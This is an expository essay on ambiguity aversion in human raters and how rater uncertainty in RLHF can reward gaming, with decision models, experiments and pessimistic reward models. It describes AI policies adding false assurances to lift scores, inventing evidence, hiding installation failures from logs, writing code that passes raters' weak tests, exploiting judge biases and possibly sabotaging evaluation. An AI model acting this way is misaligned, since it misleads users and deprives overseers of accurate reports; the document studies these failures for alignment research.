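With $\theta=10$, the two exponentials are about 0.0183 and 0.0001, their average is 0.0092, and B is worth about 0.47, so she chooses A. She is indifferent between the answers when $\theta$ is about 3.6. As $\theta$ grows without limit, the value of B falls towards 0.40, which is why Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the extreme case of their model.

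The rater's choice depends on her beliefs as well as her attitude to ambiguity. If she spreads the weight evenly over the whole range instead of placing it on the two ends, B is worth 0.56 with the same $\theta$ of 10, and she narrowly prefers it.

The smooth model can therefore describe raters who become more averse while their information stays the same, which is hard to do with maxmin. But it requires the rater to have weights over the possible probabilities, and it is unclear where she would get them if she has never seen a review with a proof. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave the model an axiomatic foundation and studied a person who believes that data would eventually reveal the true probability. That belief is reasonable for a fixed type of answer, but less so when training keeps changing the answers. In 2010 Epstein published thought experiments,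 similar to Ellsberg's, that he considered a problem for the smooth model. The reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, denies that they pose any difficulty.

### Other reasons to choose the familiar answer

A rater who chooses A over B may have reasons that have nothing to do with ambiguity.

She may be pessimistic about B rather than averse to ambiguity. If she doubts her own reading of the proof, she might put B's chance of being good at 50% and choose A because 55% is higher. Someone who doesn't mind ambiguity would do the same. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could ask her for two numbers: the known chance of winning that she would accept in exchange for a bet that B is good, and the known chance that she would accept in exchange for a bet that B is bad. The numbers add up to 1 if she has a single probability in mind, however low, and to less than 1 if she is averse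 to ambiguity.

| How the rater values bets on B | Bet that B is good | Bet that B is bad | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist with a single probability of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Maxmin | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Weighted rule, $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Smooth model, $\theta=10$, equal weight on the two ends | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Risk aversion is a dislike of uncertain results even when the odds are known. It can't explain the choice of A here, because an answer can only be good or bad, and anyone who prefers a good answer will prefer the one with the higher known chance of being good. Risk aversion could matter if answers had more grades, with B either excellent or terrible and A always decent. Telling the rater the odds for both answers would then separate the two motives, because a risk-averse rater might still choose A, but ambiguity could no longer be the reason.

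Some raters give middling scores whenever they are unsure. Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 5 and turn a value $V$ into a score of $1+4V$. A gets 3.2, and a rater who goes by the midpoint gives B 3.6. A rater who gives middling scores when unsure gives B a 3, which makes her look ambiguity-averse. Suppose a third answer is unfamiliar and its chance of being good lies between 10% and 60%. The midpoint implies a score of 2.4, but the rater who gives middling scores raises it to 3, while a maxmin rater lowers it to 1.4. Unfamiliar answers that raters expect to be poor are therefore better for telling these two kinds of rater apart than those they expect to be good.

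Finally, she may dislike reading proofs. Suppose she learns that experts checked 1,000 reviews like B and found 650 of them good. That removes almost all the ambiguity, so a rater who avoided B because of it should switch to B, while a rater who dislikes proofs would still choose A. The pessimist would also switch, so an experimenter needs the two bets as well as this test.

### What experiments have found

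Most laboratory tests follow Ellsberg's design, with a moderate chance of winning money. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) also tested small chances and losses. Each of the 501 participants chose between a bag of 100 coloured chips in known proportions and one in unknown proportions. Participants picked their own winning (or losing) colour before they heard the rules, so nobody could rig the unknown bag against them. Further choices then measured which known chance each person found as attractive as the unknown bag.

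| Bet (known bag) | Share choosing the unknown bag | Known chance equal to the unknown bag (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 48% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 53% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 9% |

Only the moderate chance of a gain, as in Ellsberg's examples, produced aversion to ambiguity, and it was mild. When the chance of winning was small, people sought ambiguity, accepting the unknown bag over a known chance that was slightly better. They also leaned that way when the chance of losing was small, but the result was significant only in the direct choice. Three more bets combined gains with losses and showed no uniform pattern. Only 34.2% chose the unknown bag for an even chance of winning or losing €10, but 67.1% did when the known bag offered a 10% chance of winning €10 and a 90% chance of losing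 it. Across all seven bets, between 63% and 82% of people were close to neutral. Kocher and colleagues also found no significant correlation between attitudes to risk and attitudes to ambiguity.

If raters behave like these participants, they won't mark down everything unfamiliar. A rater who thinks a new kind of answer is good about one time in ten might score it higher than a familiar kind known to be good equally often.

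Some economists suspect that people avoid ambiguous bets because the bets are complicated. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, by Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, tested this by having 84 actuaries and 125 university students bet on the colour of a card. The actuaries played for €200, with one in ten receiving payment, and the students for €20. Both groups valued a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards about 19% less on average than one with equal numbers of each. They were also offered a complicated bet with known odds, in which the deck was equally likely to contain 25% or 75% red cards, so the overall chance of winning was still 50%. Students valued this bet 13.6% less than the evenly split deck. Actuaries valued it only 2.3% less, and that reduction was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A dislike of complexity therefore helped to explain the students' aversion to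 ambiguity but not the actuaries'. Expert raters may be just as averse to ambiguity as other people, even if they handle complicated answers better.

Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, made the unknown urn the better bet. A player draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back, draws again, and wins $3 if the colours match. If a share $q$ of the balls is red, the chance of a match is

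$$q^2+(1-q)^2\ge \tfrac12$$

The chance is exactly 50% if the colours are balanced and higher for any other mixture, for example 5/9 if a third of the balls are red. Drawing twice from an unknown urn is therefore never worse than a simple 50–50 bet. Yet 54.9% of 708 American participants valued the simple bet more highly. On average they valued the simple bet at $1.18 and the unknown urn at $1.01.

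None of the three models predicts this if the person understands the bet. Under the maxmin rule, for instance, she is indifferent, because the worst case is 50%. The equivalent for the rater would be choosing A, with a chance of 55%, over B, with a chance between 60% and 90%.

Jabarian and Lazarus argue that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake. They checked whether 179 participants understood that lopsided urns are better. These participants did value the bet more when the urn was more lopsided, at 99 cents when it held 40 to 60 red balls out of 100, 132 cents for 60 to 100, and 208 cents for 95 to 100. But another of their tests supports the complexity explanation. They offered 158 people the same two draws from an urn whose mixture a lottery had chosen, with every mixture equally likely. All the odds were known, which gave a 67% chance of winning, yet these participants valued the bet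 about as low as the one on the unknown urn. Jabarian and Lazarus also could not rule out that people thought the urn's contents might change between draws. The experiment is good evidence that many people avoid such bets, but much weaker evidence that ambiguity is the reason.

RealKM's *The Ellsberg Paradox and the ambiguity and complexity of decision-making* describes an experiment that used a more complex version of Ellsberg's problem. Participants with low comprehension tended to choose at random, including many who had avoided ambiguity in the original version. More than two-thirds of those with high comprehension still avoided it. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, suggests that people may avoid ambiguity because somebody else knows what is in the urn in a typical experiment, and they are wary of betting against someone better informed. A rater could be wary for the same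 reason if she suspects that the company already knows whether the proof is correct.

In all of these experiments, people bet on random draws. They did not rate an AI system's answers, so ambiguity aversion among raters is still a hypothesis. An experimenter could test it by giving some raters the track record of an unfamiliar type of answer, withholding it from others, and comparing the two groups' scores.

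### Mistake or reasonable caution?

The case for calling ambiguity aversion a mistake rests on the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle". Under this principle, an event in which two options give the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them. Klibanoff and colleagues give an example with three events. Event 1 has a known probability of 1/3, and events 2 and 3 share the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet on event 1 to a bet on event 2, but prefers a bet on "2 or 3", with its known chance of 2/3, to a bet on "1 or 3". Adding event 3 to both original bets reverses her preference, which violates the principle.

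Aversion can also lead the rater to choose worse answers. If 65% of reviews with proofs are in fact good, a maxmin rater who always picks the ordinary review gets 55 good answers in 100 instead of 65. Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that a player in Ellsberg's game can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on. The rater can't do this, because they can endorse B but can't bet that B is bad.

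Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that the rater has no grounds for choosing 65% over any other number in the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers two standards that support this reply. A choice is objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. It is subjectively rational if its minimum expected value is at least as high. B is better than A if its chance is 90% and worse if it is 40%, so neither choice is objectively rational. A rater who follows the maxmin rule then chooses A, although one who follows the weighted rule could choose B. By these standards, choosing A is not a mistake. The participants who preferred the simple bet to the two-ball urn are harder to defend, because the urn was at least as good under every possible mixture.

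Klibanoff and colleagues call the normative case for ambiguity aversion debatable, but they think many people would stand by ambiguity-averse choices after reflection. Aydogan and colleagues also treat the question as open. In their study, actuaries were as ambiguity-averse as students. This weakens the view that the aversion comes from errors of calculation, since people trained in probability should make fewer of them.

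Even if aversion is reasonable for the rater, it may be unhelpful to the developer, who wants to know how good the answers are. Her value of 0.40 for B reflects both her beliefs about such reviews and her caution, and a developer who sees only her ratings can't separate the two. If the developer also uses a reward model that lowers its predictions for unfamiliar answers, B loses reward twice for the same lack of evidence.

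## Whether rater uncertainty rewards gaming

An ambiguity-averse rater gives an answer a lower score when she is less sure how good it is. A policy could then earn more by making her feel surer, even if the answer stays the same. This argument needs four premises:

1. Raters mark down answers they are unsure of.
2. A policy can change how sure raters feel.
3. Looking reliable is sometimes cheaper than giving evidence.
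4. Training reinforces whatever scores well.

All four are open to objection, and some gaming pays even when raters have no aversion to ambiguity.

### What certainty is worth to a policy

A small model shows how much a policy could gain. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a rater thinks the chance that an answer is good lies between $m-w$ and $m+w$. The midpoint $m$ is the quality she perceives, and $w$ measures her doubt. If she puts weight $\alpha$ on the worst case and $1-\alpha$ on the best, her score is

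$$\alpha(m-w)+(1-\alpha)(m+w)=m+(1-2\alpha)w$$

Cutting $w$ by one unit while $m$ stays fixed raises the score by $2\alpha-1$. The gain is the same whether real evidence or false confidence reduced the rater's doubt.

Answer B, the code review with an unfamiliar proof, had a range from 0.40 to 0.90, so $m$ is 0.65 and $w$ is 0.25. Suppose the policy learns to add a confident claim that it has verified every step, which lowers $w$ to 0.05. A maxmin rater then raises her score from 0.40 to 0.60. B now beats the ordinary review A, which scores 0.55, although the proof is no better.

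| Rater | Score for plain B | Score for B with the assured claim |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, $\alpha=1$ | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Averse, $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Neutral, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Ambiguity-seeking, $\alpha=0.3$ | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Maxmin and suspicious, $w$ rises to 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The neutral rater gives no extra reward for the claim. The ambiguity-seeking rater prefers the version that leaves her uncertain, so a policy would get a higher score from her by staying vague. The claim makes the suspicious rater wonder why she is being reassured so eagerly, and she lowers the policy's score by a quarter.

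In practice $m$ rarely stays fixed. If the policy supplies a proof that the rater can check line by line, a sound proof might move her range to 0.90–1.00, and a maxmin rater would then give a score of 0.90. An unsound proof might lower the range to 0–0.10 and the score to 0. Evidence therefore earns a higher score than false confidence when the answer is good, and a much lower one when it is bad. False confidence can also raise $m$. If the assured claim persuades a neutral rater that B's chance of being good is 0.75, she adds 0.10 to its score without being ambiguity-averse.

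### Do raters mark down what they doubt?

There is little evidence for this premise. Most people in the betting experiments by Kocher and colleagues were close to neutral about ambiguity. If raters share those people's preference for ambiguity when the chance of winning is low, vagueness could even raise an answer's rating on hard questions, where raters expect few answers to be good.

AI judges may be even less likely to mark down answers they doubt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable reward checks, concludes that judges err mostly by accepting what they should reject. The weak judge in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8% on medical questions, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% on science questions. These figures don't show when the judge was unsure, but they give no sign that it withheld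 credit in doubtful cases.

A defender of the premise can reply that a slight average aversion is enough. Suppose 30% of raters have $\alpha=0.8$, 60% are neutral and 10% have $\alpha=0.3$. The average $\alpha$ is 0.57, so cutting $w$ by 0.20 raises the average score by 0.028. If that score is the reward and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the assured version over the plain one rise by a factor of $e^{0.28}$, or about 1.3. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the factor is about 4. So training can amplify a small preference, but the effect could be too small to notice.

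Raters may also mark down answers they are unsure about for reasons other than ambiguity aversion. A pessimist who doubts her reading of a proof lowers $m$, and a policy gains by removing her pessimism. If a rater gives a 3 out of 5 whenever she is unsure, a policy gains by making her certain about answers she would otherwise score above 3 and unsure about answers she would otherwise score below 3.

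### Can a policy change how sure raters feel?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing, using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a coding model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it. They could write and run their own tests. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and compared the model before and after training, without telling raters which version they were judging.

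During training, the reward came from stand-ins for human raters. For the reading task, the researchers used a reward model trained either on human judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI systems. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
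|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they can't reflect a change in which questions it got wrong. In the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

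In the reading task, raters accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence after training. That fits the premise, though stated confidence is a rough guide to doubt. Pay in this task depended only on whether the verdict was right, so raters had no financial reason to report their confidence carefully. In the programming task, the pay encouraged raters to overstate their confidence. A verdict with 100% confidence earned \$9 if correct and \$1 if wrong, one with 75% confidence earned \$4 or \$2, and admitting to being unsure earned \$2, so a rater with no idea could expect \$5 by guessing with full confidence. Wen and colleagues warn readers not to treat these confidence levels as true probabilities.

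The trained reading model invented evidence more persuasively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

The programs don't fit the simple explanation that training reduces raters' doubt. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which should have made raters less sure of them. But the raters relied on their own tests, which were too easy. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's, yet it passed every test the rater wrote. Making the code harder to read may have pushed raters towards a check that the trained model could pass.

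*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later looked for several kinds of misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, training also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The same training therefore increased both weasel words, which are vague, and unverified claims, which can sound quite certain. The ratings don't show how much either style contributed to satisfaction.

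Raters could in principle learn to ignore an assured tone, since it is no longer evidence of anything if every answer has it. But each rater sees only a sample of answers, often under time pressure. The policy also keeps changing during training, so what a rater learned from earlier answers may not apply to later ones.

### Does training favour appearance over evidence?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of text), but the code cut them to a few hundred before giving them to the policy. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument,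 but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible without being able to check it.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose but accuracy did not. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again cut the passage for the policy and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

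The critique is limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human raters. In the programming task, they found that the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

The people in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers, but the critique changes the likely cause. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so persuasion was about the only thing left to improve. Once both had the text, accuracy was the easier way to earn reward. Training is therefore most likely to favour looking reliable when the policy can't produce real evidence or the rater can't check it. The unfamiliar proof in answer B could be such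 a case.

Training can reinforce only behaviour that the policy tries, so the claim that it reinforces "whatever scores well" is also too strong. Some researchers study gaming by building known biases into an AI judge, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does to see what triggers it. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment with eight such biases. Policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, taking longer when a bias had less to do with the task, and never exploited the other two.

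A better judge doesn't always solve the problem. In other experiments covered by the synthesis, policies learned to game judges that did not reason before scoring, regardless of the judge's size. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fooled the more trusted judge used to check their answers, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

### Hiding failures and proving successes

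*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyzes what a policy learns when raters see only part of what it did. In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards, but the rater sees only the log.

The assistant has three reasonable options: try to install CUDA with a full log, try with error messages suppressed, or stop after installing the drivers. Installing the drivers is worth 1, and CUDA adds 10 if the installation works. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1 because the rater dislikes not being told about it.

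If the log says nothing about CUDA, either the assistant stopped, which is worth 1, or it hid a failure, which is worth −5. Let $h$ be the rater's belief that it hid a failure. She values a silent log at

$$(1-h)\cdot 1+h\cdot(-5)=1-6h$$

A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, so hiding it looks better to the rater whenever $1-6h>-4$, or $h<5/6$. The table compares two cases. In the first, the rater is trusting ($h=0.5$) and CUDA installs successfully half the time. In the second, the rater is suspicious ($h=0.9$) and CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten.

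| What the assistant does | True value, 50% success | Value to the trusting rater | True value, 10% success | Value to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries with a full log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

With the trusting rater, training favours hiding errors, although a full log is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better than the truly best policy, and the rater overestimates its results by more on average.

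When the rater is suspicious, stopping is the best action but looks like a cover-up. Training instead favours attempting an installation that fails nine times in ten, because the log will at least show that the assistant is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, in which the policy leads the rater to underestimate its results less but performs worse at the task.

Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these problems must appear under certain conditions. A simple identity explains why. For any policy,

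$$\text{apparent value}=\text{true value}+\text{average overestimate}-\text{average underestimate}$$

Suppose the policy that looks best has a lower true value than the policy that is actually best. Since its apparent value is higher, raters must overestimate it more than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

The theorem assumes that what the policy does fully determines what the rater sees, and it describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited comparisons. In small simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues found that the learned behaviour largely matched the theory. These simulations tested the mathematics, not how real raters or language models behave. The definitions don't require a policy to understand or intend deception, since trial and error can produce the same behaviour.

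The rater in this example averages over her beliefs, so she is neutral towards ambiguity, yet she still rewards hiding errors. Ambiguity aversion can even discourage hiding. Suppose she knows only that $h$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and CUDA installs half the time. A rater who goes by the midpoint of 0.6 values a silent log at −2.6 and rewards hiding. A maxmin rater values it at −4.4, which is worse than an admitted failure, so she doesn't reward hiding. But ambiguity aversion can also replace hiding with another kind of gaming. If CUDA installs only one time in ten, the maxmin rater's caution leads to overjustification, whereas the rater who goes by the midpoint still rewards hiding.

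Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, gave Filan a household example in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child practises deceptive inflation by sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustifies by repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents will see it. Filan suggested that overjustification is partly a downside of not trusting the AI blindly, and that a developer might welcome the extra information. Emmons agreed that it can be seen as a downside of caution and did not consider it a new danger in itself.

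They also discussed whether a rater could get the best policy by choosing how suspicious to be. In the installation example, this works when CUDA usually installs, because any $h$ above 5/6 makes the full log the winning option. It fails when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three. Stopping is then the best option, but a hidden attempt always looks better to the rater because it ends either in a visible success or in the same silent log as stopping.

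### Qualities that nobody measures

Gaming can also arise when the reward leaves out part of the work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this in 1991 with an agent who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, paying for the measured task draws the agent away from the unmeasured one. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a fixed salary can work better than a strong incentive. In George Baker's 1992 model, incentives distort behaviour when the actions that raise the measure are not the ones that create the most value.

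Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply these ideas to AI training. In their model, a policy divides a limited budget $B$ among $N$ qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, but the reward covers only the first $K$ of them. The policy behaves as if it were solving

$$\max_{e_1,\dots,e_N\ge 0}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde w_i\,g_i(e_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i\le B$$

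$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward covers quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here $e_i$ is the effort spent on quality $i$, and $g_i$ turns effort into quality with diminishing returns. The developer values the quality at $w_i$, and the reward gives it weight $r_i$. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's goals, which the policy has partly adopted.

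Suppose a developer values completeness and accuracy equally, with a weight of 1 each, but the reward covers only completeness, also with a weight of 1. Let the quality of each be the square root of the effort spent on it, so the developer would want effort split evenly. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the policy's weights are 1 for completeness and 0.5 for accuracy. Effort is proportional to the square of each weight, so 80% goes to completeness and 20% to accuracy. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, accuracy gets only about 1%.

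Wang and Huang prove the general case in their Proposition 1. If the reward leaves out some qualities and has some influence on behaviour, the policy underinvests in the omitted qualities, and the developer gets less than the best possible result. The proof requires neither ambiguity aversion nor uncertainty about the qualities that raters do score.

Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should find their axioms deniable. But their proof also relies on the behavioural equation above and on the assumption that the reward ignores some qualities completely. Having fewer scores than qualities doesn't guarantee distortion. In the example, a single reward equal to completeness plus accuracy would still produce the ideal even split. Baker's question, whether the measure moves with the true goal, is more useful than counting the numbers in the reward.

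Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$, to predict which qualities a policy will neglect or overdo. In their example of flattery, if raters can't easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward gives too little weight to accuracy and too much to user satisfaction. The policy then becomes less accurate, even though raters were supposed to score accuracy.

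With a fixed budget, a policy can underinvest in a quality whose index is above 1, although Wang and Huang interpret such a value as overinvestment. For example, if the developer values three qualities equally, the reward weights are 2, 10 and 0, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, then the index for the first quality is 1.5. Yet in the square-root model that quality gets only 7% of the effort, rather than the ideal third, because the second quality takes 92%. Comparing the index values with one another is more informative than checking whether each exceeds 1.

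The experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues shows the pattern that the multitask model predicts. In the medical task with a strong judge, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present, but they became less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. The experiment shows that checking answers accurately against the wrong list of criteria can reward worse answers, but it isn't a clean test of the multitask model because nobody measured how the policy divided a fixed budget.

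Proposition 2 concerns systems that use tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and pairs of tools add more, such as whether one tool's output suits the next. If every pair matters, four tools create at least 10 qualities and twenty create at least 210. A developer who can check two qualities per tool covers up to 80% of them with four tools but at most 19% with twenty. Wang and Huang proved that the share covered falls towards zero if the budget for checking grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They also claim that distortion must keep growing as coverage falls, but they rely on Proposition 1, which establishes that there is a loss, not that it increases. Their count also gives a trivial interaction between tools the same weight as a dangerous one.

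Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some threshold of capability, a policy would start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They also conjecture that greater capability could then leave the developer worse off. They have only a partial argument, which assumes that a policy can invest in weakening evaluation and that evaluation covers no more, and perhaps less, as capability grows. They also haven't shown in general that the net benefit of such sabotage rises in the way the threshold argument requires.

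An ambiguity-averse rater would work against this strategy if she marked down whatever she couldn't follow. But in the study by Wen and colleagues, raters did not reject more wrong code when programs were unreadable. They relied on tests instead, which the programs passed.

### Does a trained policy have costs?

Wang and Huang's model requires only a limited resource, such as the number of tokens in an answer, and a policy that behaves as if it were dividing that resource between competing uses. Economists usually also assume that an agent dislikes effort, but there is little reason to think that a language model dislikes checking a fact more than inventing one, and Wang and Huang's model doesn't require this. They propose checking whether a language model's token use under different budgets fits the assumed behaviour, but leave such experiments to future work.

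A token budget captures some trade-offs between qualities. A policy with 300 tokens for a code review can't use the same tokens for both a reassuring introduction and a test result. But Wang and Huang acknowledge that some qualities may improve together, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, which would reduce the distortion.

Training creates another kind of cost through the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose the starting policy writes an assured but unchecked review in 10% of its attempts and a properly checked one in 0.1%. If each earns 0.2 more than a plain review and $\beta$ is 0.1, training makes both about seven times as likely relative to the plain review. The unchecked version remains 100 times as common as the checked one. To draw level, the checked review would have to earn an extra

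$$\beta\ln 100\approx 0.46$$

"Cheap" behaviour here means behaviour that was already common. Rare behaviour is also harder to discover. In 64 attempts, the policy has about a 6% chance of writing at least one properly checked review that training could reinforce.

Wang and colleagues make a similar argument in their survey of reward hacking. When developers compress many goals into one score, the score still rewards features such as length and formatting, which are easier to produce than better reasoning. However, a developer could reduce the advantage of merely sounding sure by showing the model many properly checked reviews before reinforcement learning, which would make checking more common at the start. Describing behaviours as cheap or costly is therefore useful for predicting which ones training will favour, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the policy dislikes honest work.

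### Which gaming needs ambiguity aversion?

Only one of these kinds of gaming requires the rater to be ambiguity-averse. In it, a policy reduces her doubt without changing her best estimate of quality. In the width model, this increases the reward only if $\alpha$ is above one half. Vagueness that leaves her best estimate unchanged increases the reward if she is ambiguity-seeking, or if she gives middling scores to answers she would otherwise mark low.

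Invented evidence, hidden failures and flattery can all earn a higher reward from a neutral rater, because they raise her estimate of the answer's quality. They still depend on her uncertainty in a broader sense, since she couldn't be fooled about facts she already knew. Neglect of unmeasured qualities doesn't depend on uncertainty at all. A rater may know that an answer is too long, but if the form covers only completeness, the reward won't reflect the excess length.

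Wen and colleagues found that raters accepted more wrong answers, which could be due to higher estimates, less ambiguity or both. These two causes could be separated with the same pair of bets that distinguishes pessimism from ambiguity aversion, one that an answer is good and one that it is bad. A maxmin rater's values for the bets add up to $1-2w$, which is 0.50 for plain answer B. If an assured tone only narrows her range to $w=0.05$, the sum rises to 0.90. If it only raises her midpoint to 0.75, the sum stays at 0.50.

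## Reward models that mark down uncertain answers

A reward model is most likely to overrate an answer when it was trained on few comparisons of similar answers. Many researchers have therefore proposed lowering the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain, and they call the result a pessimistic reward. An ordinary RLHF reward model outputs a single number, so a developer first needs a way to measure its uncertainty.

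### How a reward model can represent uncertainty

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several reward models that differ in, for example, their random starting points. Suppose five models score an ordinary code review between 1.1 and 1.9, but score a review with an unfamiliar proof between 0.4 and 3.5. The wider spread suggests that the training data did not determine the value of the second review. Developers must put the models' scores on a common scale before comparing them, because human comparisons determine only differences between rewards.

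A single model can also predict a distribution of rewards, $p(r\mid x,y)$. In one version, developers treat only the weights of the final layer as uncertain. The model then outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for each answer, with little extra computation.

Developers can also measure how much people's ratings of the same answer vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines this variance with disagreement among the models in an ensemble.

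An ensemble mainly detects sparse data, so it misses raters' hesitation unless they are judging something rare, such as the first few reviews with proofs. The variance of the ratings does reflect hesitation, but it also rises when confident raters disagree.

### Deriving the pessimistic reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for how much to subtract. They use distributionally robust optimization, which means choosing what does best when the true distribution may be worse than the estimated one. An imaginary adversary replaces the predicted distribution $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays a cost for moving away from $p$:

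$$\tilde r(x,y)=\inf_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value the adversary can reach. The maxmin rule also takes a worst case, but over a fixed set of distributions, whereas here the adversary may choose any distribution and $\beta$ sets the penalty for choosing an extreme one.

To solve the problem, define a version of $p$ that gives more weight to low rewards:

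$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]}$$

Writing out the divergence between $Q$ and $Q^*$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Only the divergence on the right depends on $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$, so the lowest value is

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

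In the smooth model, an ambiguity-averse rater finds an uncertain bet as attractive as a bet with some known chance. This reward has the same form as that known chance, with $\theta=1/\beta$. A developer who trains on it builds into the reward model the ambiguity aversion that the smooth model attributes to some people.

If $p$ is a normal distribution, $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ equals $e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, and the formula becomes

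$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

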